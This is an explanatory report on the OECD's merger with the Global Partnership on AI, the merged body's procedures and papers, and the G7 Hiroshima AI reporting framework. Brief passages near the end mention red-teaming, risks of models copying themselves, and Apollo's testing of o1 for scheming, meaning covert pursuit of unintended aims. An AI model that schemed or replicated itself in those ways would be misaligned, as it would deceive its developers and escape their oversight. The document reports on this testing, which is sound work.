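# The OECD Working Party on AI Governance and the merged Global Partnership on AI, 2024 to 2025

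## Why the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI merged their work

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental initiative on the responsible development and use of AI. Fifteen members launched it in June 2020. In July 2024 it combined its work with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation in which 38 countries, most of them wealthy, compare policies and agree on common standards. The joint body kept the GPAI name, but OECD staff run it under OECD rules of procedure. It began with 44 member countries, and the European Union also takes part.

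The merger combined the OECD's Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance (AIGO), in which government officials review AI policy, with the original GPAI's community of outside experts, who carried out applied projects. Both bodies were based on the same principles and had their secretariats at the OECD, so a merger looks natural in hindsight, but GPAI's ministers were still promising to strengthen its independence in December 2023.

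### AIGO, a working party of officials

The OECD's top body is its Council, where ambassadors from the member countries sit with the European Commission. Under it are committees for broad fields of policy, and each committee has one or more working parties, which are standing meetings of national officials on narrower subjects. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) describes a Secretariat that does the day-to-day work and supplies the committees and working parties with analysis. AIGO's parent committee is the Digital Policy Committee, known until 2024 as the Committee on Digital Economy Policy.

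That committee began its work on AI in 2018 by forming an informal expert group to scope a set of principles. The group also went by the abbreviation AIGO, which still causes confusion. The OECD's list of its participants includes academics and officials, some from non-member countries such as Singapore and Russia. The group's proposal became the basis of the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD's members adopted in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Five principles concern AI systems and the people responsible for them: benefit to people and the planet, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The other five are recommendations to governments on research funding, data and infrastructure, regulation, skills, and international co-operation.

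The committee liked the method and in July 2019 agreed to create an informal advisory network, the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), whose mandate it has renewed every year since. One of the network's groups studied national AI policies and in June 2021 published a review of how countries were carrying out the five recommendations to governments. In March 2022 the committee turned this group into the present AIGO, which is an official body. Under the terms of reference that the OECD set for the network, its expert groups can advise but cannot take official decisions or issue official guidance. The remaining expert groups feed their work into the OECD programme through AIGO.

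According to the OECD, AIGO directs the Digital Policy Committee's whole work programme on AI, which covers the analysis of national AI strategies, impact assessment, approaches to trustworthy AI, the data published on the OECD's online AI Policy Observatory, and foresight. Its first priority is to help governments put the AI Principles into practice. Governments nominate the delegates, who are mostly the officials in charge of AI policy at home. Recognised groups representing business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community also take part.

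The revision of the OECD's definition of an "AI system" shows how officials prepare a text and ambassadors then adopt it. The Digital Policy Committee approved a draft in a joint session with AIGO on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) retains it.

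### The original GPAI, a partnership built around experts

*A new institution for governing AI* (Brookings, 2024), by Andrew Wyckoff, a former OECD director of science, technology and innovation, traces the Global Partnership on AI to a more ambitious proposal that Canada and France made in 2018. They wanted an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, through which scientists assess the evidence on climate for governments. At the G7 summit in Biarritz, every member except the United States backed the idea. The United States agreed in 2020, partly, in Wyckoff's account, because it wanted to shape the project and build a coalition that would isolate China. The name was changed because the Trump administration disliked its similarity to that of the climate panel. The United States also supported placing the secretariat at the OECD and basing the partnership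 on the OECD AI Principles.

GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) lists the founders as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* records that membership later grew to 28 countries and the EU. Six of those countries were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

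The original GPAI carried out projects, while AIGO worked on policy. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) limited it to applying AI and implementing the principles, rather than "developing high-level AI norms or policy". Its experts served three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of a country or employer. They worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The Steering Committee, where experts held six of the twelve seats, drew up the annual work plan, and governments approved it. The experts who wrote each report were responsible for it. By 2023 GPAI had about 150 experts, according to its *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023). Of these, 56 per cent were scientists and 6 per cent came from government institutions.

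The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat in Paris, and OECD staff could attend GPAI's meetings as permanent observers, but every GPAI publication had to carry a disclaimer stating that GPAI was a separate entity. The secretariat served the governments and had no authority over the technical substance of the experts' work. Support for the experts came from the Expert Support Centres, nationally funded institutes that were at first in Montreal and Paris, with one in Tokyo added later.

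Wyckoff thinks this design had three problems. Because the Montreal and Paris centres organised all the substantive work, other members felt that Canada and France were in charge. Funding was short and unpredictable, and staff kept changing. Governments find it very hard to pay into another government's institute, and GPAI had attracted members with the expectation that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. He considers disagreement over GPAI's mission the most serious problem. Many experts had joined expecting to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that policy belonged to governments and that GPAI should produce practical tools. This led to frustration and, Wyckoff writes, few useful outputs.

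GPAI's own papers support the point about funding. In 2021 it told prospective members that they would support the secretariat mainly through voluntary contributions. The terms of November 2022 called for equal shares, committed before the year began, but the contributions remained voluntary. The record on outputs is more contested. Inma Martinez, who chaired the expert group, reported in 2023 that it had delivered 18 projects that year and that some of its advice had reached the US Congress and the European Commission. Neither she nor Wyckoff is a neutral source, since Martinez was defending her own group's work and Wyckoff had led the part of the OECD that covered AI. The number of projects also does not show whether anyone used them.

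### From a failed negotiation to New Delhi

An expiring agreement forced a decision. A memorandum of understanding between Canada, France and the OECD, which provided for the OECD to host GPAI's secretariat, was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members spent part of that year trying to negotiate a replacement but failed, and settled for a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024. The concept note of 26 June 2024 that became the blueprint for the merger records the failure but gives no reason for it (GPAI, 2024).

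At a summit in New Delhi, ministers approved GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) on 13 December, reaffirming their dedication to GPAI's "independent and unique identity". They also welcomed the chair's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future structure. Eighteen members joined at first, and the group met five times between January and May 2024.

On 7 March it put two options to the Executive Council, the working-level meeting of all GPAI members:

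1. Keep the existing governance structure and move the secretariat outside the OECD.
2. Create a new joint body with the OECD, under the GPAI name.

The Executive Council chose the second option that day. The first option was closer to what ministers had promised in December, but it would have required a new host and, very probably, more money. Members were each contributing EUR 54,000 a year to the secretariat, or roughly EUR 1.6 million in total if all 29 paid in full. Wyckoff's Brookings essay puts the minimum for a new international body at five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. The two figures are not fully comparable, since Canada, France and Japan paid for their centres separately, but the gap gives some idea of why independence looked expensive.

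The Executive Council told the working group to fill in the details, keep GPAI's identity and brand, make participation inclusive, ensure the operation served its members, and make it easier to work with experts. On 4 June it approved a draft on condition that the text say more about the Expert Support Centres. One member, not named in the concept note, then asked for more clarification on equal footing and budgetary oversight. The Executive Council agreed the final wording on 26 June and sent it to ministers for written approval. Ministers had until 28 June, two days before the hosting arrangement expired, to comment, and silence counted as consent.

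The public announcement followed on 3 July 2024 at a ministerial meeting in New Delhi chaired by Jitin Prasada, an Indian minister of state. The Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024) reports that vice-ministerial and ministerial representatives of Japan and Serbia spoke, and that senior officials from the OECD and UNESCO attended. The Indian government release presents the outcome as proof of India's leadership on AI. In the New Delhi Declaration, GPAI (2024) announced "a renewed vision for GPAI through an integrated partnership with the OECD". The ministers also recalled their pledge of the previous December to an independent identity for GPAI, but did not explain how this was compatible with the partnership.

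### The terms of the bargain

The case for merging rested largely on efficiency. In the concept note, GPAI argued that a single secretariat would end the overlap between two sets of staff, reduce administrative complexity and lower what members paid. The OECD's core budget for AI, to which all OECD countries contribute, would cover most of the cost. In its announcement, the OECD (2024) put more weight on reach and on connecting policy with research. Duplication was already a concern in 2022, when the terms of reference provided for the OECD to join every GPAI working group so that the two programmes did not cover the same ground.

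Under the proposal, the annual fee for countries outside the OECD would fall from EUR 54,000 to EUR 20,000. Those already paying to take part in AIGO or its parent committee would owe only the GPAI fee. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* still lists EUR 20,000 as the annual dues for countries that want to join.

In exchange, the six non-OECD countries became a smaller share of the membership. The OECD counts 44 members, made up of its own 38 plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Sixteen OECD countries that had never belonged to GPAI joined at once, which cut the non-OECD share of member countries from six in 28 to six in 44. The original GPAI's rules let a two-thirds majority override an objection, and under that rule the 38 OECD countries could easily have outvoted the other six.

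This is probably why the negotiators cared so much about "equal footing". The concept note defines it as the absence of any "distinctions or disparities between members" in discussions, decisions and the running of the programme. Nationals of every member were also to become eligible for posts in the secretariat. Decisions in the new governing bodies, including the admission of new members, would require consensus. India or Senegal can therefore block a proposal just as the United States can. Any one member can also keep an applicant out, which is in tension with the ministers' wish to bring in more low- and middle-income countries. Applicants must also adhere to the OECD AI Principles.

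The six members from outside the OECD have less control than the others over the partnership's money. The unnamed member's request led to a paragraph under which the partnership approves its own budget and financing, "understanding that it will ultimately comprise a part" of the overall OECD budget. The OECD adopts that overall budget through its own procedures, and the six have no ambassadors on the OECD Council. They gained a say over the partnership's spending plans but have no vote in the organisation that supplies most of the funds. The ministers in New Delhi called the result a partnership on equal footing, while the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources told its public that members had agreed "to integrate GPAI into the OECD structure". The Australian description fits the budget and the rules of procedure better.

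The Expert Support Centres worried instead about whether they would still have projects of their own to run once the OECD Secretariat took charge of the work programme. The final text gave each centre a seat on the new Steering Group, which prepares decisions, and observer status in the Plenary, where the members take them. An annex allows experts and centres to pursue projects outside the agreed programme under a separate, affiliated brand. They must first tell the members, who have three weeks to comment, and the partnership's budget will not pay for these projects. A report now needs the member governments' approval to carry the GPAI name. Before the merger, experts could publish under that name on their own responsibility if they included a disclaimer.

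## How the merged body decides and what it worked on

The Plenary is the main working meeting of the merged GPAI, and all members sit in it. It must approve a report before the report can carry the GPAI name. Under the concept note that GPAI approved in June 2024, the Plenary adopts the programme of work and the budget, admits new members, and reviews, approves and declassifies reports. (Declassification is the OECD's term for releasing an internal document for publication.) The Plenary meets at least twice a year, in Paris or in a member country, and delegates receive the papers three weeks ahead.

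The merged body decides by consensus, either during a session or by written procedure between sessions. The concept note contains no voting rule for cases where consensus fails. Business, civil society, trade unions, the technical community, the Expert Support Centres and the co-chairs of the expert groups take part as observers. They can speak but have no part in the decision. Outside countries and organisations such as UNESCO can also observe if the members agree.

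A smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's decisions but makes none itself. It was meant to meet about once a month. Representatives of business, unions, civil society and the Expert Support Centres sit on it alongside governments and can propose projects, so it is probably the best place for an outsider to influence the programme. The Plenary chooses the group every year. For the rest of 2024, the government seats went to countries on either the original GPAI's Steering Committee or AIGO's bureau, the delegates who steer the working party between meetings. That made 15 countries plus the European Union, all of them on AIGO's bureau except India and Serbia. Those two were also the only countries from outside the OECD, though two of 15 is about the same share as in the full membership, where six of 44 were from outside it.

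Ministers meet in the Council, normally once a year, to set the general direction and endorse the Plenary's work. Whoever chairs the Plenary also chairs the Steering Group and the Council. The chair is expected to pay for the Council meeting, since GPAI's regular budget does not cover it. India shared the chair in late 2024 with Slovakia, which held it because it chaired AIGO. Serbia and Slovakia shared the chair in 2025.

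The experts have less formal power than they had on the original GPAI's Steering Committee. They now advise on a programme that governments adopt and the OECD Secretariat carries out. The new expert community combines the original GPAI's experts with the OECD's ONE AI network and has more than 500 people, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Members nominate experts, the Secretariat can invite others, and government officials can also join. Experts no longer serve three-year terms. When the expert group on AI futures met on 14 November 2024, right after the first Plenary, its co-chairs were the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery (OECD, 2025).

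### From outline to publication

GPAI laid down this route for a written report:

1. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group comments on the outline.
3. The Plenary comments on the outline, which the Secretariat may have revised by then.
4. The Secretariat writes the full text in consultation with the experts.
5. The Plenary comments on the text or, when it is ready, approves and declassifies it.
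6. The Secretariat publishes it with the GPAI and OECD logos.

Online databases and tools go through a simpler process that doesn't end in formal approval. The Secretariat shows a proposal to the Steering Group and the Plenary, revises it, and asks the Plenary for comments before the tool goes live.

The OECD began *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers on open-weight models, before the merger and finished it afterward. Developers of these models publish the trained weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for others to download. According to the foreword, AIGO discussed an outline in November 2023 and a draft in June 2024. GPAI discussed the paper in December 2024, and approved and declassified it by written procedure on 25 June 2025, two weeks after that month's Plenary. The OECD published it in August, 21 months after AIGO discussed the outline.

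The foreword does not mention the Steering Group. AIGO had dealt with the outline before the Steering Group existed, so the Steering Group step may have been skipped, or OECD staff may not list preparatory meetings in forewords. The acknowledgements include 19 delegations, among them Croatia and Thailand, which are not GPAI members.

In the paper, the OECD calls "open source" a misleading term for AI, because weights are not source code and because developers can release some parts of a model and withhold others. It advises assessing the marginal risks and benefits of releasing weights, meaning what the release adds to what people can already do with closed models and existing technology. The paper takes no position on whether governments should restrict such releases. It was unlikely to take one, because any of 44 countries could block it.

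Before the merger, an OECD committee gave papers their final approval. Perset and Aranda (2024) took their paper defining AI incidents through five AIGO meetings, and the Digital Policy Committee declassified it on 14 March 2024. The Plenary now gives final approval to GPAI papers, and its non-OECD members have an equal say.

In practice, the "affiliated" brand for experts' projects outside the agreed programme has become "GPAI-associated". The Expert Support Centre in Tokyo used this label for a workshop on 28 and 29 May 2025, where more than 170 people worked on project ideas about AI in developing economies, open-source AI, the compatibility of national rules, and multilingual AI. The OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025), an account of the workshop, carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own.

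The label applies to the project, whichever institute runs it. The same Tokyo centre also works with the OECD Secretariat on an agentic AI project in the official programme, so its staff need the Plenary's approval for some of their work and only have to notify members about the rest.

### What became of AIGO

AIGO still exists on paper as a separate OECD working party, but the public documents leave it unclear whether it still holds separate meetings.

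The concept note did not abolish AIGO. It made AIGO's chair a co-chair of the Plenary, and a footnote on fees mentions GPAI members that also take part in AIGO, which suggests that GPAI expected AIGO to continue. The OECD has also kept two document series. *AI Openness* has a GPAI code, while the OECD's (2026) technical paper on the OECD.AI Index has a 2025 AIGO code. The technical paper's foreword records discussions in AIGO and the Digital Policy Committee and does not mention GPAI.

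The best evidence that AIGO met is a progress report on the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI that the OECD wrote for the European Commission. OECD staff presented it to AIGO in June 2025, the same month the GPAI Plenary met at the OECD's conference centre. AIGO could have met on another day, or in a session attached to the Plenary with many of the same officials present. A session attached to the Plenary would have reduced travel, but no document confirms that this happened.

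Other papers suggest a closer merger. The cover of *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) places GPAI directly under the Digital Policy Committee, the same position AIGO holds in the OECD hierarchy. The paper's acknowledgements credit both AIGO and GPAI with overseeing the work.

The surviving AIGO papers may reflect a division of labour between AIGO and the Plenary. The Index compares OECD member countries and the progress report covers EU members, so neither needed the approval of India or Brazil. This explanation is a guess from two documents, but it fits them better than the idea that AIGO and the Plenary are one meeting under two names.

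### Meetings and new members

The first Plenary met on 12 and 13 November 2024. The Council met in Belgrade on 4 December, chaired by Serbia's science minister, Jelena Begović. One exchange in the meeting record shows how consensus worked in practice (GPAI, 2024). Someone suggested that the ministers' declaration should cite the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. Begović replied that the members were "not fully aligned" on this and proposed keeping to the text from the drafting sessions. The reference stayed out, although UNESCO had a representative at the meeting. The record does not list the countries on either side.

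Because decisions required consensus, delegations that wanted the reference had to choose between a declaration without it and no declaration. Even the agreed text did not have complete consensus. One delegation needed more time to get approval at home, so the declaration took effect only once every government had finished its procedures. Another filed a written note on how it understood the word "gender".

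The final declaration (GPAI, 2024) confirmed that the official name would remain GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". Ministers promised analysis and best practices on employment, data governance, intellectual property, risk, environmental effects, agriculture, biotechnology and the gaps between richer and poorer countries. The list is broad enough to cover almost any AI project, and ministers set no deadlines or targets.

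Ministers met again in Paris on 9 February 2025, the day before the AI Action Summit opened there. The Government of Serbia announced that its foreign minister would open the meeting with his French and Slovak counterparts. The next Plenary, from 10 to 12 June 2025, reviewed progress on that year's workplan. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on the Tokyo Center’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) calls this Plenary the second since the merger. By that count, the Plenary of 12 to 14 November 2025 was the third, although PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* (2026) calls it the fourth. Delegates in November discussed proposals for the 2026 workplan, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025).

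In Belgrade, the ministers agreed to meet next in Bratislava at the end of 2025. It is unclear whether they did. The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit, and the summary by GPAI (2026) cites the Belgrade declaration as guiding its work but doesn't mention Bratislava. Either the Bratislava meeting did not take place or it produced no declaration that the co-chairs chose to cite.

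The New Delhi meeting also departed from the 2024 plan. Singapore and South Korea co-chaired it, but India hosted. It ended with a summary by the co-chairs, whereas all the members had negotiated a declaration at the Belgrade meeting. A chairs' summary is easier to produce because diplomats do not normally have to agree on every line.

At New Delhi the ministers welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members, which brought GPAI to 46 countries and the European Union. Eight of the 46 are outside the OECD. Applicants must adhere to the OECD AI Principles, be able to nominate knowledgeable experts, and demonstrate a proactive role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights". The co-chairs presented their accession as a sign of GPAI's growing appeal and did not explain how members had applied the human rights condition to Saudi Arabia. Both new members are high-income countries, so the hope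 expressed in Belgrade of attracting developing economies remains largely unmet.

### The work of 2025

The best-known product of the merged GPAI's first year, apart from the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct, is a common format for reporting AI incidents, published in February 2025. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, human and other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

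Perset and colleagues built the format by collecting 88 criteria from four existing resources. Three of these resources belonged to the OECD: its scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, and its AI Incidents Monitor. The fourth was the AI Incidents Database of the Responsible AI Collaborative. They kept a criterion if it appeared in at least three of the four resources or added an essential detail. This left 29 criteria, of which seven are mandatory. The short mandatory list makes it easier for someone who knows little about a system to file a report, but many reports may lack the technical detail that regulators want.

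The format does not replace national reporting rules, and it gives no advice on preventing or correcting failures. The OECD planned to test it by accepting outside submissions to its AI Incidents Monitor, which collects incidents from news media. Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* reports that the average number of incidents in the media rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025. Direct reports would be useful because more press interest in AI would raise that figure even if the number of harmful events stayed the same.

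AIGO discussed the incident paper in June 2024, the Plenary discussed it in November, and GPAI approved it by written procedure on 13 December. The merged body finished the paper, but most of the work came before the merger.

The agentic AI project is a better test of the new arrangements. In June 2025 the Secretariat told the Plenary that it was preparing the project with the Tokyo centre. By November the Plenary had a paper to discuss, and more than 190 experts attended a workshop on it. The OECD published the paper on 13 February 2026.

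The OECD's paper on agentic AI compares definitions from 18 sources, according to PPC Land. In the OECD's usage, an AI agent perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy to reach specific goals. Agentic AI generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide up a complex task and pursue it over a longer period. The paper also grades autonomy by the human's role. At the lowest level, the system only makes recommendations. At the second, it acts if a person approves, and at the third, it acts unless a person stops it. At the highest level, it acts without human involvement. These distinctions are useful for drafting liability rules, but the OECD left accountability for later work.

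It is harder to assign the monitoring of national policies to one body. AIGO received the report on the EU's Coordinated Plan, and the report's foreword mentions delegates' feedback but no approval by GPAI. AIGO and the Digital Policy Committee also discussed the OECD.AI Index, which combines 28 indicators to measure how far countries have carried out the five recommendations to governments in the OECD AI Principles. The OECD's Policy Navigator, a database of policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, is more closely linked to GPAI. The ministers at New Delhi named expanding it among their priorities.

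The AI capability indicators of June 2025 came from the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation, which developed them over five years with more than 50 outside experts. They were not a GPAI product, although the OECD lists them beside the incident framework in its Policy Navigator entry, *Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO)*. In the acknowledgements, the OECD thanks the centre's governing board and mentions neither AIGO nor GPAI. The indicators cover nine human abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity, vision and manipulation, each with five levels leading up to full human equivalence. In this trial version, the OECD placed the AI systems of the time at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Such ratings age quickly, and the OECD said it would devise a procedure for updating them before releasing a full version.

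The AI Policy Toolkit carries the GPAI name. Costa Rica's representative, Marlon Avalos, explained in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* that Costa Rica started the project because many developing countries lacked the means to turn the OECD AI Principles into policy. The OECD was to develop a self-assessment and a collection of good practices through workshops in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

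The first version of the toolkit came out in 2026. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes an online guide with an AI-powered search function that helps officials find policy examples and adapt them to national circumstances. The article does not mention a self-assessment. Because the toolkit is an online platform, GPAI's rules required the Secretariat to ask the Plenary for comments before the launch, but not to get its formal approval. Costa Rica, Italy, France, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union contributed, along with French and Inter-American development banks. The OECD plans to add more policy examples and guidance for particular sectors.

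## How the Hiroshima reporting framework works

The Hiroshima reporting framework is a questionnaire in which organisations publicly report how they manage the risks of their AI systems. The OECD Secretariat runs it, but it is a project of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies in which the European Union also takes part. The G7 wrote the code of conduct on which the questionnaire is based and asked the OECD for a way to monitor how organisations apply it.

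### The code of conduct

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Japan in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) recount in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. It produced a set of guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and, in October 2023, a more detailed code for developers. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary, and the G7 meant it to serve while governments worked out more lasting rules. It covers "the most advanced AI systems" but sets no threshold of computing power or capability for deciding which systems those are. Developers should take 11 actions:

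1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's development and use.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish each system's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
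6. Invest in security, including safeguards against insiders.
7. Where technically feasible, use watermarks or other methods that let people recognise AI-generated content.
8. Give priority to research that reduces risks to society, safety and security.
9. Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help develop international technical standards and use them where appropriate.
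11. Manage the quality of data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Under Action 1, the most detailed, developers should combine internal and independent tests, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The G7 lists dangers to look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. But developers only commit to "devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate". A company could say it follows the code after very little testing, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. In the same document, the G7 promised to develop monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD, the original GPAI and others.

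### From Trento to the pilot

Italy took up that promise during its G7 presidency in 2024. Ministers meeting in Trento on 15 March committed to putting the code into practice, and the G7's working group of digital officials called on the OECD to find ways to monitor its use. G7 leaders backed a reporting framework at their summit in Apulia in June.

The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations that advised on the drafting. Fourteen were companies or parts of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other three were a German research centre, a French measurement laboratory and SaferAI, a non-profit. Involving the companies probably made them more willing to fill in the form and less likely to face questions they would refuse to answer. Even so, Meta and Mistral AI were not among the 24 organisations that had submitted a report by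 late November 2025.

The OECD then piloted a draft. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) dates the pilot from 9 July to 6 September 2024, although the OECD later gave 19 July as the first day. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part: Britain, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United States. None came from France or Italy. The participants included developers, start-ups, research institutes and firms that sell AI auditing. The G7 kept their answers confidential so that they would speak freely.

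Participants liked the draft's coverage and its close match with the code, according to the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). Their complaints were mostly practical:

- Fourteen of the 20 wanted repetitive questions merged.
- Thirteen wanted more flexible formatting, such as bullet points and links.
- Twelve wanted clearer instructions, with word limits and examples.
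- Nine wanted explanations of terms such as "advanced AI systems" and "unreasonable risks".
- Six wanted a better fit with other voluntary schemes, such as the commitments companies had made to the White House.
- Six wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of these were worried about commercially sensitive information.

In the version that the OECD launched, companies can use bullet points and links, and the OECD tells them to leave out confidential material. Several questions now contain three or more questions each, probably because earlier questions were merged. One covers the metrics a company uses, its channels for reporting problems, and its rewards for people who find flaws.

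The merging did not remove the repetition. Bogen and colleagues found that about a third of the reports still relied on references to the company's own earlier answers. There are no page limits. The first question still refers to "unreasonable risks" without defining them, so each company has to supply its own definition. Participants had also suggested letting companies disclose only aggregate results, but the OECD publishes every report in full.

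### Who is in charge

The framework opened on 7 February 2025 at an event that the OECD hosted with the French government, three days before the AI Action Summit in Paris. On its *G7 reporting framework* page, the OECD says the G7 launched the framework and the OECD "supported the G7" in developing it. In practice, the OECD Secretariat built the online form, and it receives, publishes and analyses the reports. The G7 kept control of the revision after the pilot.

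From the public record, AIGO appears to have played a small part. Bertuzzi (2024) reports in *AI code of conduct reporting framework unveiled for companies*, an article for the news service MLex, that AIGO delegates saw the pilot version at a meeting on 24 June 2024. The 38 OECD members were to comment on it in July. There is no public record that AIGO approved it.

The merged GPAI's Plenary could not have approved the pilot, since it first met in November 2024, two months after the pilot ended. Nothing shows that it approved the final framework. The Secretariat wrote the report on the pilot and the Italian government published it, with a disclaimer that its positions did not necessarily reflect the official views of OECD or G7 members. The report has no approval note naming GPAI and giving a date, as the OECD's paper on open-weight models does. The simplest explanation is that a project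 commissioned by the G7 did not need the consent of GPAI's 44 members, though delegates may have discussed the framework without a public record.

India and Brazil, which are GPAI members outside the G7, can block a GPAI report in the Plenary. They had no such power over the questionnaire, even though companies based in both countries may answer it. Infosys, an Indian company, did so in December 2025.

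### What the first version contains

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections, each tied to particular actions in the code.

| Section | Questions | Actions in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
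| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 |
| 6. Research and investment in safety and societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

All the questions call for a written answer except a yes-or-no question on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks. In *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*, the OECD estimates that the whole form takes three to four hours, depending on how easily a company can gather the information.

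The questions concern an organisation's practices, and none requires a test score or the number of incidents in the past year. The OECD also left out the code's list of specific dangers. The words "biological" and "nuclear" do not appear in the form, and the cybersecurity questions cover the protection of the company's own systems, not whether its models could help hackers. A developer can therefore answer all 39 questions without saying whether it tests for the most serious risks in action 1. This is the framework's largest omission, because a company's general policies reveal least about those risks.

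Organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI systems may report if they are based in an OECD country, a GPAI country or another jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. The OECD's definition of "advanced" AI systems is much the same as its general definition of an AI system, so it excludes very few systems. Bogen and colleagues note that deployers are eligible too, although the G7 wrote the code of conduct for developers. Early participants included Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

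### From pledge to publication

By the day of the launch, thirteen companies had pledged to report, according to the OECD. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). The OECD set 15 April 2025 as the deadline for the first round and accepted reports on a rolling basis after that. It lists twelve of the thirteen reports as published in April 2025 and Amazon's as published on 31 October.

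The organisation fills in the form online and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the questions and answers on the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* page, the Secretariat then checks that the organisation is based in an eligible place, that every question has an answer ("not applicable" is accepted), and that the links work. The OECD may request further information, including material that it will not publish, but it does not assess whether the answers are true or whether the organisation's practices are good.

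The framework does not score or rank organisations. Those that commit to the code and complete the form appear with their logos under the "HAIP Brand", which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. Customers could easily mistake the logo for either.

The only penalty is removal from the brand page. The OECD may remove an organisation that gives false information, acts inconsistently with its report, goes more than a year without submitting a new one, fails to answer a request for more information, or turns out to be based in an ineligible place. Because the Secretariat does not check the substance of reports, it would probably learn of a false answer only from a journalist, a researcher or a former employee.

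The OECD has been inconsistent about annual updates. At the launch it said organisations were "welcome" to update their reports every year, but the rules on its website require them to. SoftBank and Preferred Networks reported in April 2025, and as of 19 November 2026 the OECD's list still included their first reports but no second ones. The OECD could have removed the two companies from its brand page, which may be separate from the list, but the list would not show this.

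### One question, two answers

The third question in section 1 is about how an organisation tests whether a system is fit to leave the development stage. OpenAI and a small German consultancy called Data Privacy and AI both answered it in April 2025.

According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages between them, tested GPT-4o before its release. They had access to successive versions of the model over several months. OpenAI also lists the US and British AI safety institutes and two independent organisations, METR and Apollo, as having tested its models. METR tested how well o1 could work autonomously and do AI research, and Apollo tested it for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend.

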